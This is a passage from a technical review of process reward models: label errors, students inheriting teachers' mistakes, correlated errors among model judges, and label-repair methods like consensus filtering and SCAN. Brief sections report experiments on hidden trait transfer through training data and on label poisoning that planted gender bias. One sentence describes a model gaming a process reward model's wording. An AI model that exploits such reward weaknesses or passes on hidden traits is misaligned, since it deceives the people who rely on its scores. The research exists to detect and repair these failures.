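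The table shows how several models did on correct and incorrect steps. The figures for models with "Qwen", "ThinkPRM" or "GenPRM" in their names come from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Song and colleagues.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |
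| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

A reward model that accepts 95% of correct steps can still reject many flawless solutions, because a solution passes only if all its steps do. If each correct step had a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, a flawless solution with 13 steps would pass about half the time, and longer ones would pass less often.

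Some of the missed errors are debatable because PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors, and these can be correct. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.1 on redundancy and circular reasoning, but 71.0 on the soundness of the reasoning. A model trained only to check correctness isn't taught to reject true but unnecessary statements.

The cut-off for accepting a step may also affect a model's score. Song and colleagues report an overall score of 65.1 for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model in one table and 36.2 in another, where it accepts only 30.1% of correct steps. They don't explain the difference, but a different cut-off could produce it.

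### Could unequal numbers of labels explain the leniency?

Agrawal and colleagues offer an explanation for lenient reward models that doesn't require any wrong labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. A flawed solution usually contains several good steps before its first error, so most steps can be correct even when most solutions are wrong. Agrawal and colleagues argue that ordinary cross-entropy training on such data teaches a model to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

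The effect follows from Bayes' rule. When 73.1% of steps are labelled correct, the prior odds that a step is correct are 2.7 to 1. The student should score a step below 0.5 only if its text is more than 2.7 times as likely for an incorrect step as for a correct one. If the text gives no evidence either way, the best score is 0.73, which counts as acceptance. The imbalance makes little difference on obvious errors, because the evidence outweighs the prior odds. It should therefore make the student lenient mainly on errors that are hard for it to detect.

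The balance varies between datasets. *Athena* (2025), which trains reward models for problems that include images, counts 76% of PRM800K's steps as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad. In its own set of rollout labels, 81% of steps are correct, which raises the starting odds to 4.3 to 1.

The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels supports the imbalance explanation. It passed at least 86% of the flawless solutions in every problem set but located at most 53% of the errors. People had labelled its data with some care, so its leniency is unlikely to have come from the labels. A reward model's leniency is therefore weak evidence that its labels were wrong.

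Agrawal and colleagues' own experiments support the imbalance explanation less than one might expect. They continued training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that followed the same partial solution, so the data were perfectly balanced. If imbalance were the main cause, and further training could undo it, ordinary cross-entropy on these pairs should have made the model much stricter. But the share of incorrect steps it accepted fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%.

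A loss that compared the scores within each pair lowered the share to 61.8% on the same data. Agrawal and colleagues then made more pairs by using a later step of the same solution as an incorrect next step, since it comes too early even if it is true. Their full method, PRISM, used 132,000 pairs and gradually increased the difficulty, which lowered the share to 47.1%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training with the extra data. The loss and the order of training thus mattered more than the balance, although the model may still have been influenced by its original data, whose balance is unknown.

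PRISM also made the model reject more correct steps, 12.7% instead of 4.3%. On OlympiadBench, after three rounds of training, the model located 58.5% of first errors instead of 54.6%, but passed 72.6% of flawless solutions instead of 85.5%. Its F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. On this test at least, the method mostly reduced missed errors by raising more false alarms. Agrawal and colleagues consider that worthwhile, because they expect false positives, meaning wrong steps that the model accepts, to do more harm in use.

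*Athena* tested the imbalance more directly by repeating the training solutions that contained errors. Best-of-8 accuracy on a set of visual mathematics problems was 74.8% without repetition, 75.2% with two or five copies, and 74.9% with ten. But best-of-8 is a poor measure of leniency, and repeating a whole solution also repeats its correct steps, so the labels may have stayed unbalanced.

Imbalance could explain why the student with rollout labels rejected most flawless olympiad solutions only if the labels on hard problems were mostly negative, and then the teacher itself would have created the imbalance. A teacher can also create an imbalance toward positive labels. Suppose 27% of steps are wrong and a judge accepts half of the wrong ones. The share of steps labeled correct rises from 73% to 86.5%, and the starting odds rise from 2.7:1 to 6.4:1. A lenient teacher can therefore make its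 student lenient even on kinds of error that the teacher marks as wrong, so imbalance and inherited bias overlap.

Differences between starting models, rather than labels, could also explain the gaps in scores. On Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd's own reward model passed 73.0% of flawless solutions, while the Qwen model trained on the same team's data passed 95.0%. On PRMBench, an older Llemma model trained on PRM800K scored 52.0, slightly below the two RLHFlow models with rollout labels, which scored 54.2 and 54.4. Without the controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a reader could easily conclude from these figures that human labels make no difference.

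### Do students repeat their own teachers' mistakes?

Reward models have been trained on other reward models' step labels since at least 2023, when Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model, built on GPT-4, to label solutions for smaller ones pretrained with about 200 times less computation. The large model was slightly biased towards positive labels, so they counted a step as incorrect whenever the model gave more than a 20% chance of a negative label.

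Lightman and colleagues trained three series of small models on identical solutions. One series learned from the large model's step labels, another from its labels for whole solutions, and the third from whether the final answer was right. The models trained on step labels were best at choosing among 500 solutions. Training on the large model's labels for whole solutions also worked better than training on answer checks, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the large model's ability to reject solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

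Lightman and colleagues report that the large model occasionally missed counting mistakes, and show it accepting a solution that claims a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10. Lowering the cut-off to 20% would not correct the label if the model gave a wrong step a high probability of being right. The small models may well have learned to accept the same counting mistakes, but their published tests check only final answers.

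No published study appears to measure whether a process reward model agrees with its own teacher on the teacher's mistakes. Overall scores can't settle this, because a weak student misses most of the errors that any teacher misses, even without copying. On Omni-MATH, Zhang and colleagues' judge failed to locate the first error in 63.4% of flawed solutions. The student trained on its labels located only 22.3% of first errors, so it must have failed on at least 65% of the solutions where the judge failed, even if all its successes were among them. But the student trained on rollout labels, which never saw the judge's labels, located even fewer errors and must have failed on at least 81% of those same solutions.

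Testing whether the judge's student learned its mistakes requires comparing their verdicts on each solution. If it did, it should repeat the judge's wrong verdicts more often than the student trained on rollout labels does. False alarms would be especially informative, because a student would be unlikely to flag the same step of an error-free solution as the judge by chance. Zhang and colleagues ran the judge and both students on the same 3,400 ProcessBench solutions, so the individual verdicts would be enough for this test, but the paper reports only totals.

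*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trains a reward model without step labels, using the judgement already present in a language model. On the four ProcessBench sets, the reward model scored 8.5 to 13.3 F1 points higher than a judge built on the same language model. The higher scores don't show whether it inherited the judge's mistakes, since it could have corrected some and kept others.

Studies of other kinds of models come closer to the missing test. *Mid-Harness* (2026) trains a small model to choose actions for AI agents by imitating GPT-5.6 Sol, and measures how often the two prefer the same action on new tasks. The training increased their agreement, but the paper doesn't measure agreement separately for cases where GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong.

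*Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does separate them, though its student writes solutions to visual problems instead of scoring them. It takes new questions on which the teacher made a verified error and sorts the student's answers into those that repeat the teacher's claim, those that are wrong in another way, and those that are right. The student sometimes avoided the teacher's error but still got the answer wrong. The same three categories would work for a reward model's verdicts on where the first error is.

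*What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of an inherited blind spot, using image generation. A teacher model made pictures, a program based on an object detector filtered them, and a student model trained on those that passed. The program often accepted pictures in which an object floated near another instead of touching it. When these made up 9.8% of the training pictures, the student's accuracy at drawing objects in contact fell by 13.8 points, while its score on a separate set of prompts changed by no more than a point. The same program did no harm with a different teacher, because that teacher seldom drew floating objects.

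## Whether language models share each other's mistakes

A student model trained on a judge's labels is often closely related to the judge. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen models wrote the solutions, a Qwen model judged the steps, and another Qwen model learned from the labels. If all three have the same weaknesses, the solutions will contain the mistakes that the judge misses. Little in the student's prior training will counteract the wrong labels, and it may learn them easily because its pretraining already favors the same errors. A second judge with the same weaknesses cannot correct the first judge's labels.

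How serious this is depends on how often language models make the same mistakes. Nearly all the evidence comes from labels or scores for whole answers.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A measure called error consistency allows for this:

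(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 94% of questions, the score is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Each model then shares seven in ten of its errors with the other, compared with one in ten if the errors were unrelated.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to multiple-choice questions. Its version, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives each option and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA reduces to the formula above, so researchers could apply it directly to step labels.

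Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

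Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Some of the remaining correlation could still reflect accuracy, since multiple-choice scores are an imperfect measure of how accurate the free-text answers marked by the judges were. But it would also arise if judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

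A judge from another company may still share the mistakes of the model it judges. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

### Similar teachers and students

Goel and colleagues also used open models to repeat the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 yes-or-no language tasks. Each label applied to a whole question rather than a single step.

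Students gained less from training when their errors already resembled the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. The 180 training runs share seven models and 15 tasks, which makes them weaker evidence than 180 independent experiments. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

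They also measured copying more directly, using test questions that the teacher got wrong and that a copy of the student trained on true labels got right. The student trained on the teacher's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. Each question had only two possible answers, so on the other 28.1% it gave the same wrong answer as the teacher. Some of these errors would have occurred anyway, because two training runs never produce identical models. The student avoided most of the teacher's mistakes that it was capable of avoiding, but it probably copied a substantial minority.

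The student also learned things from its teacher that the copy had not learned from true labels. When the teacher was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. A teacher with different strengths can therefore be useful even if it is weaker overall, which is a reason to choose a judge unlike the student.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A majority vote among several judges can correct errors that only a few of them make, but not errors that most of them share. If three judges each mislabel 10 steps in every 100 and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8 steps in 100. If all three mislabel the same 5 steps because of a shared blind spot, and make their other errors independently, the majority is wrong on 5.8 steps in 100. With nine judges who share that blind spot, the majority would still be wrong on 5.0 steps in 100, whereas with nine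 independent judges it would be wrong on fewer than one step in a thousand.

A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the example, φ is about 0.47, so three judges are worth 1.5 independent votes and nine are worth 1.9. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/φ, or 2.1 votes.

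In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. This task is a little like checking one inference in a solution, but each item was separate and received one label. The majority view of 100 people determined the correct label.

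On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

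Some of these items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most annotators may not be wrong. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where ambiguity should matter less. To account for difficulty, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained little of the shortfall. Shared difficulty may explain more than this suggests, because questions that people find clear can still be hard for language models.

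Mixing model families barely helped. Judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.389 across families, only 0.047 lower than within them. The pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. This is a concern for step labelling, where judges usually write out an analysis. But Kohli's result doesn't apply to combining a judge with rollouts, because rollout errors have a different cause.

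### Traits that pass between related models

Another concern about related models, besides shared mistakes, is that training data can carry traits that nobody can see in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved cats and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on the lists. The second model became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

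Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on how the models were trained and prompted. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also required the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. When Qwen's default prompt was used for both, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With an empty prompt at test time, the same models mentioned wolves in at most 13.1% of answers.

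In those experiments the student imitated text from its teacher, whereas a process reward model learns only from verdicts. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. A neutral Qwen model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model, told to love a particular animal, chose the best and worst of five lists. Training the first model on these choices shifted its preference towards the judge's animal, and swapping best and worst shifted it away. The effect was weakest for pandas. The labels compared whole outputs, and to make the bias easy to transmit, the researchers ranked each list by how much the animal prompt raised the judge's probability of writing it. In ordinary labels, the judge's view of quality would dilute such a signal.

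Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage by using the judge's full score as the reward. They tried 48 combinations of student model, animal pair, type of text and way of giving the judge its preference. In 17, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's. The effects were small, and in the largest, the relative likelihood of the two animal names differed by about 18% between students trained under judges with opposite preferences. The animals that students named changed in only two combinations, and chance could explain those changes.

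Kim and Choi then replaced the judge with a model from another family and detected no transfer in any combination. They also detected none with larger judges, including one from the student's own family, in the combinations they tested. These judges still had the preference, and it still affected their scores, but it raised the scores of different texts, so the student didn't move in the same direction. This is the best evidence that relatedness matters for hidden traits. Ordinary labelling mistakes, however, are visible in the step. If a judge keeps accepting a sign error, a student from any family can learn the pattern.

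### Tastes for length, style and a model's own output

Language models used as judges favor certain styles of answer, in addition to missing some errors. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for human annotators. The order of the answers had little effect on the judges' choices, so not every bias reported in older judges persists.

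Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether such preferences pass to student models and then distort evaluation. They trained students on whole answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, and had the same three models judge the students' answers. Their score measures how much each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The score for a pair of judges is the average of this excess for their two students.

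With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero could mean that the students did not pick up the judges' preferences, or that the two judges have the same preferences and so favour both students equally. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the GPT-4o and Gemini score, so style seems to account for much of the effect.

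Most of this effect came from imitating text. When Li and colleagues instead trained student models on a model's choices between pairs of the students' own answers, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Students therefore seem to learn much less about a judge's preferences from its verdicts than from its writing. A reward model might still learn more from verdicts than these students did, because it is trained specifically to predict them.

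In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS models rank whole answers according to written principles that discourage flattering the user. They then fitted a reward model, in the form of a weighted list of criteria, to each model's rankings. The reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, the one for Qwen a weight near zero, and the one for GPT-OSS a negative weight. The same principles therefore produced different rewards depending on the judge, and the reward for Gemma favored the flattery that the principles discourage.

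In a separate experiment, Gaebler and colleagues deliberately changed more and more preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. They trained ordinary neural reward models on the labels, then used these models to select answers for further training. The resulting language models gave more stereotyped job advice and film recommendations, although the labels concerned only jobs. Reward models limited to a fixed list of criteria that could not express which gender benefited passed on little of the bias.

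A reward model can also have a stronger preference than its labels show. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on data whose labels they describe as human. When only one of two answers in the training data used lists or similar structure, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. On new pairs, the reward models and judges they tested chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. The two sets of answers differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but theory predicts that a student with no other evidence will exaggerate its teacher's preferences in this way.

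The usual bias towards long answers can even reverse in reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models short and long versions of correct answers to grade-school problems, along with wrong answers. An older model was more likely to prefer the correct answer when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the length bias, were less likely to. Reward models clearly learn such biases from their data, but their biases can differ from those usually found in judges.

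A preference that student and judge share is also weak evidence of transfer, because both may have had it from the start. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models' values to the Llama and Gemma models they were built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. It also found an effect of training data, as reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favoured Tulu models' answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did. Separating the base model's influence from that of the labels requires training the same base model on labels from different judges.

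Self-preference may be smaller than early reports suggested. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a judge's own output. In the research it reviews, strong judges often preferred their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers were right. Only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference held up under a stricter test.

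### From whole answers to steps

The results on taste probably apply least to mathematics. Li and colleagues found the smallest leakage on questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics, and a single step usually leaves less room for a distinctive style than a whole reply. Taste could matter more where judging a step is a matter of opinion. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), for example, trains a small Llama model on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts about whether each reasoning step is biased. If GPT-4o-mini has its own idea of what counts as a stereotype, there is no answer key to correct its labels.

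The results on shared mistakes should carry over better, because a judge that misunderstands a piece of mathematics will misjudge it in a single step as well as in a whole answer. The similarity scores themselves won't carry over, since Goel and colleagues measured them only on multiple-choice questions and left process supervision to future work. A judge looking for the first error in a ten-step solution can choose any step or none, so two judges have many more ways to make different mistakes than they do on a yes-or-no question. Correlated errors could therefore affect the labelled location of an error less than the verdict on whether there is one. But when two judges overlook the same error, both pass the step, and the extra ways to disagree don't help.

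Some evidence suggests that process reward models also respond to style. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a language model learned to earn higher scores from a process reward model, and 43% of the gain disappeared when its responses were rephrased. The scores must have depended partly on wording, but this dependence could have come from the reward model's labels, its pretraining, or the solutions it trained on.

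## Repairs to the labels and what they reveal about the cause

Researchers can test how much of a reward model's weakness comes from its labels by correcting some of those labels and training the same model again. If the new model judges steps better, errors in the labels were part of the problem. But most repairs also change something else. Some discard solutions, which alters the mix of problems and the balance of correct and incorrect steps, and others add a second teacher.

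### New labels for the same solutions

Xie and colleagues ran the best-controlled test. Qwen models generated 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model generated eight continuations from each step. Two training sets used these same solutions and continuations, one with ordinary hard labels and the other with labels that discounted some of the successful continuations.

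The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge to decide which successful continuations to discount. For each one, they gave the judge the problem, the earlier steps, the step being labelled and the continuation. The judge checked whether the continuation fixed a flaw in that step, then ruled the step correct or incorrect. If it ruled the step incorrect, the continuation no longer counted as a success. If a step had succeeded only through such fixes, its label changed from correct to incorrect.

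The average ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the student found the first error, and the second is the percentage of error-free solutions it accepted. The last column shows the results with a second repair added, in which the student revises its own labels.

| Problem set | Ordinary rollout labels | Self-corrected successes discounted | Labels also revised by the student |
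|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.2 / 92.7 | 55.6 / 94.5 | 65.5 / 95.1 |
| MATH | 21.5 / 77.8 | 41.9 / 78.5 | 55.2 / 79.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.6 / 60.1 | 22.5 / 61.2 | 35.8 / 60.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.9 / 54.6 | 20.8 / 55.7 | 32.9 / 61.9 |

The accuracies in the middle column imply an average F1 of about 47, slightly higher than the reported 44.3, but the three students rank in the same order either way.

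The student trained on the repaired labels was better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones. Discounting successes can only turn "correct" labels into "incorrect" ones, which alone could have made the student stricter, whichever labels had changed. But a student that was merely stricter would have rejected more flawless solutions, and this one accepted slightly more of them on every problem set. The improvement is good evidence that false positives in the rollout labels had caused the first student to miss errors.

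The evidence is weaker for a smaller student with 1.5 billion parameters. The same repair raised its average F1 from 26.0 to 32.4, but the student passed fewer flawless solutions on all four sets. On GSM8K, the share of flawless solutions it passed fell from 89.3% to 76.2%. The changed balance of labels could explain much of the gain in F1.

The judge may also have contributed some of its own mathematical knowledge, since it is explicitly asked whether the step is correct. It judges poorly when it sees only the solution. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists an average ProcessBench F1 of 32.6 for it, well below the score of the student it helped to train. Its task is presumably much easier when it also reads a continuation that fixes the step.

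### Keeping solutions on which two teachers agree

Consensus filtering, the method behind Qwen's released reward models, removes suspicious solutions instead of changing their labels. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollout labels and the judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed on which step contained the first error or agreed that there was no error.

They first tried this on their 860,000 solutions and kept about 350,000. F1 was 40.1 with all the rollout labels and 46.3 with the filtered ones. Using less data is unlikely to have helped in itself, because more than tripling the unfiltered rollout data had made no difference to F1. A random 40% of the unfiltered data would probably also have scored about 40.

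However, the judge's labels on all 860,000 solutions gave 46.5. The two teachers' labels are identical on the solutions that passed the filter, so the filtered set is also a subset of the judge's data. At this scale, filtering raised the rollout labels to the judge's level but not above it.

In the second trial, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million, and the gain was much larger. F1 with hard labels rose from 40.2 to 66.5, though best-of-8 accuracy rose by less than two points, to 67.2%. Increasing the filtered data from 350,000 to 1.5 million solutions added about 20 points of F1, whereas increasing the unfiltered data from 860,000 to 3 million had added 0.1. Systematic label errors would produce this pattern, because a student improves with more correct labels but not with more examples of the same errors. Training a student on the judge's labels for all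 3 million solutions would make the comparison firmer, since results with those labels might also have improved with scale.

On the same 1.5 million filtered solutions, soft labels gave an F1 of 49.3, about 17 points lower than hard labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels give many correct steps values below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect ones. The gap is strong evidence that a label measuring the chance of success is a poor label for correctness, although the two models also used different loss functions.

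Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter model scores 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label its data, so the smaller model cannot simply be reproducing the judge's verdicts. On Omni-MATH, the judge located 36.6% of first errors and the smaller model located 55.2%. Even if the smaller model located every error that the judge did, it must also have located at least 29% of those the judge missed or misplaced. On MATH, the same calculation gives at least 40%. But the smaller model raised more false alarms on Omni-MATH, where it passed 83.0% of flawless solutions and the judge passed 90.9%.

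But the student trained on only some of the judge's labels. A flawed solution that the judge approved stayed in the training data only if the rollouts also found no error in it. This filter removed many of the judge's mistakes, so the student could outscore the judge even if it learned the errors that remained. The earlier student, trained on all the judge's labels, scored 14.7 points below the judge. The released model's success therefore doesn't show whether a student avoids learning the errors that remain after filtering.

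Some errors survive filtering because both teachers can mislabel the same step. Suppose rollouts and a judge each mislabel 20% of steps of some kind, independently. Out of 100 such steps, they agree on 64 correct labels and 4 wrong ones, so keeping only those steps cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. If each mislabels 60% of the steps, they agree on 16 correct labels and 36 wrong ones, and filtering raises the error rate from 60% to 69%. If they mislabel exactly the same steps, they never disagree, and filtering changes nothing.

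The label errors that remain after filtering are probably mostly mistakes that both teachers missed. When two teachers both misplace a mistake, they often choose different steps, so the filter discards the solution, but if they both overlook it, their labels agree and the solution stays. Pairing a judge with rollouts works better than pairing it with a second language model, since judges share many of their errors.

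Filtering can discard accurate labels even when it works. Rollouts mark the sign slip before squaring as correct, while a judge that recalculates marks it as incorrect. Because they disagree, the filter discards the solution, including the judge's accurate label. The student no longer learns that the slip is acceptable, but it has to learn from other examples that the slip is wrong.

### Adjusting for the completer's ability

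Some repairs use no judge. SCAN, which Ding and colleagues developed from their audit, relies on two of the audit's findings. Rollout labels are more accurate on problems that the completer usually solves, and when they misplace an error on those problems, the labeled position is usually slightly too late.

The completer, a Qwen mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters, first attempts each problem 64 or 128 times. The researchers set aside the problems it seldom solves. For the rest, they treat every solution with a right answer as error-free, without checking its steps. They run continuations only on solutions with wrong answers, eight from each step in order, and stop at the first step from which all eight fail.

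That step gets a label of 0. The two steps before it get a soft label,

min(c / s, 1)

where c is the share of continuations that succeed from the step and s is the share of attempts that succeed from the beginning. All earlier steps get a label of 1. If three of eight continuations succeed and the completer solves the problem in 75% of its attempts, the label is 0.375/0.75, or 0.5. If it solves the problem in only half its attempts, the same three successes give 0.75. Dividing by s is meant to stop a weak completer from making steps look worse than they are. The soft labels allow for the chance that the real error occurred a step or two earlier.

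Ding and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1 after training on 197,000 samples from three completers. The lower score comes from prompting the untrained model to judge steps, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of cleaner labels. Training on 101,000 samples from the 1.5-billion-parameter completer alone gave a score of 56.8, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' student got from human labels.

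In a fairer test, the researchers combined rollout labels with labels from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and trained one model with SCAN's repairs and one without, each on 100,000 samples. F1 was 52.5 without the repairs and 60.8 with them. Because the label sources and the amount of data were the same, the repairs account for the 8.3-point gain. However, the repairs include choosing easier problems, so the gain doesn't come only from adjusting labels.

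Ding and colleagues also used ProcessBench to test how many wrong labels SCAN removes. The error rate fell from 51.8% to 29.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen completer, and from 56.2% to 19.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama completer. Much of that fall probably comes from leaving out problems that the completers seldom solve.

Without the repairs, the student soon began to overfit the wrong labels. Ding and colleagues trained it for a single pass over the data, so it was probably not just memorizing individual labels. It seems to have learned regular errors in the labels, as OpenAI's large students did from their weak teachers.

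The student trained on SCAN's repaired labels still rejects many correct solutions. The version that used the 1.5-billion-parameter completer's labels located 41.6% of first errors on Omni-MATH but passed only 52.7% of flawless solutions, while the student trained on human labels located 29.8% and passed about 86%. Unrepaired rollout labels had also produced students that rejected many correct solutions to hard problems, and premature error labels seemed the likely cause. SCAN leaves out the problems where premature labels are most common, yet its student has a similar fault. Unfamiliar, difficult problems may therefore explain part of the fault, but not all of it, because the human labels also cover only competition problems and the student trained on them passed far more flawless solutions.

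SCAN also can't correct the sign slip before squaring. It accepts solutions with right answers unchecked, so it labels that slip correct every time.

### Letting the student revise its labels

The second repair by Xie and colleagues uses the student's own scores to correct the labels. After training on the filtered labels, the student scores every step in the training data. If its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. The researchers then train on the revised labels and repeat the process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

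This raised average F1 from 44.3 to 57.4 on the same 128,000 solutions. The method resembles the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used, which also mixed the teacher's labels with the student's own verdicts. Both methods assume that when the student's verdict differs from the label, the label is more likely to be wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that few wrong labels remain after their first repair. But in their audit, about a third of the filtered labels still differed from human ones.

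Revision can reduce label errors or entrench them, depending on how often the original labels are wrong. Suppose a kind of wrong step is labeled 1 ("correct") 20% of the time, and the student has learned to score it 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, each wrong label of 1 becomes 0.2 and the correct labels of 0 stay, so the average label falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Now suppose 80% of the labels are wrong and the student scores the step 0.8. The correct labels of 0, which were the only evidence against the error, become 0.8 while the wrong labels stay, and the average rises from 0.8 to 0.96.

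Neither change moves the student's score across a cut-off of 0.5, so a student that had fully learned the original labels would give the same verdicts before and after revision. The large improvement suggests that the real student had not fully learned them and that revision helped it learn the majority pattern from limited data. The extra rounds of training may also have helped. Training a student for as many rounds on unrevised labels would show how much.

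Revision seems to depend on what the student already knows. The 1.5-billion-parameter student improved from 32.4 to 39.0, about half the larger student's gain. Its F1 on OlympiadBench fell from 22.8 to 21.4. Burns and colleagues likewise found that their confidence loss slightly harmed small students.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* goes further and trains its reward model, uPRM, entirely on the judgement of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with no step labels or known answers. For each possible place of the first error, the researchers write out the solution with a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected one. They then read off the probability that the language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step j is

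log p⁻(j) + the sum of log p⁺(t) over all earlier steps t

where p⁻ and p⁺ are the probabilities of a minus and a plus. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. An error at step 2 has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288 for no error, so step 2 is the better guess.

The researchers place about 13 marked solutions in one sequence, so the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then train a copy of the same language model with reinforcement learning to propose error locations that score well together. Once trained, the copy judges each solution separately.

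On ProcessBench, uPRM's F1 scores ranged from 39.8 on Omni-MATH to 58.3 on GSM8K. The comparison judge, which used the same language model and prompt but scored solutions one at a time, got 26.6 and 49.8 on those sets. The largest gain in locating errors was on Omni-MATH, where uPRM located the error in 34% of flawed solutions and the judge in 19%. uPRM both located more errors and passed more flawless solutions than the judge on all four problem sets, so it was not simply stricter. A student can therefore improve on the judgements it learns from, even without true labels. Requiring consistent verdicts across many solutions can remove errors that the original model makes only occasionally.

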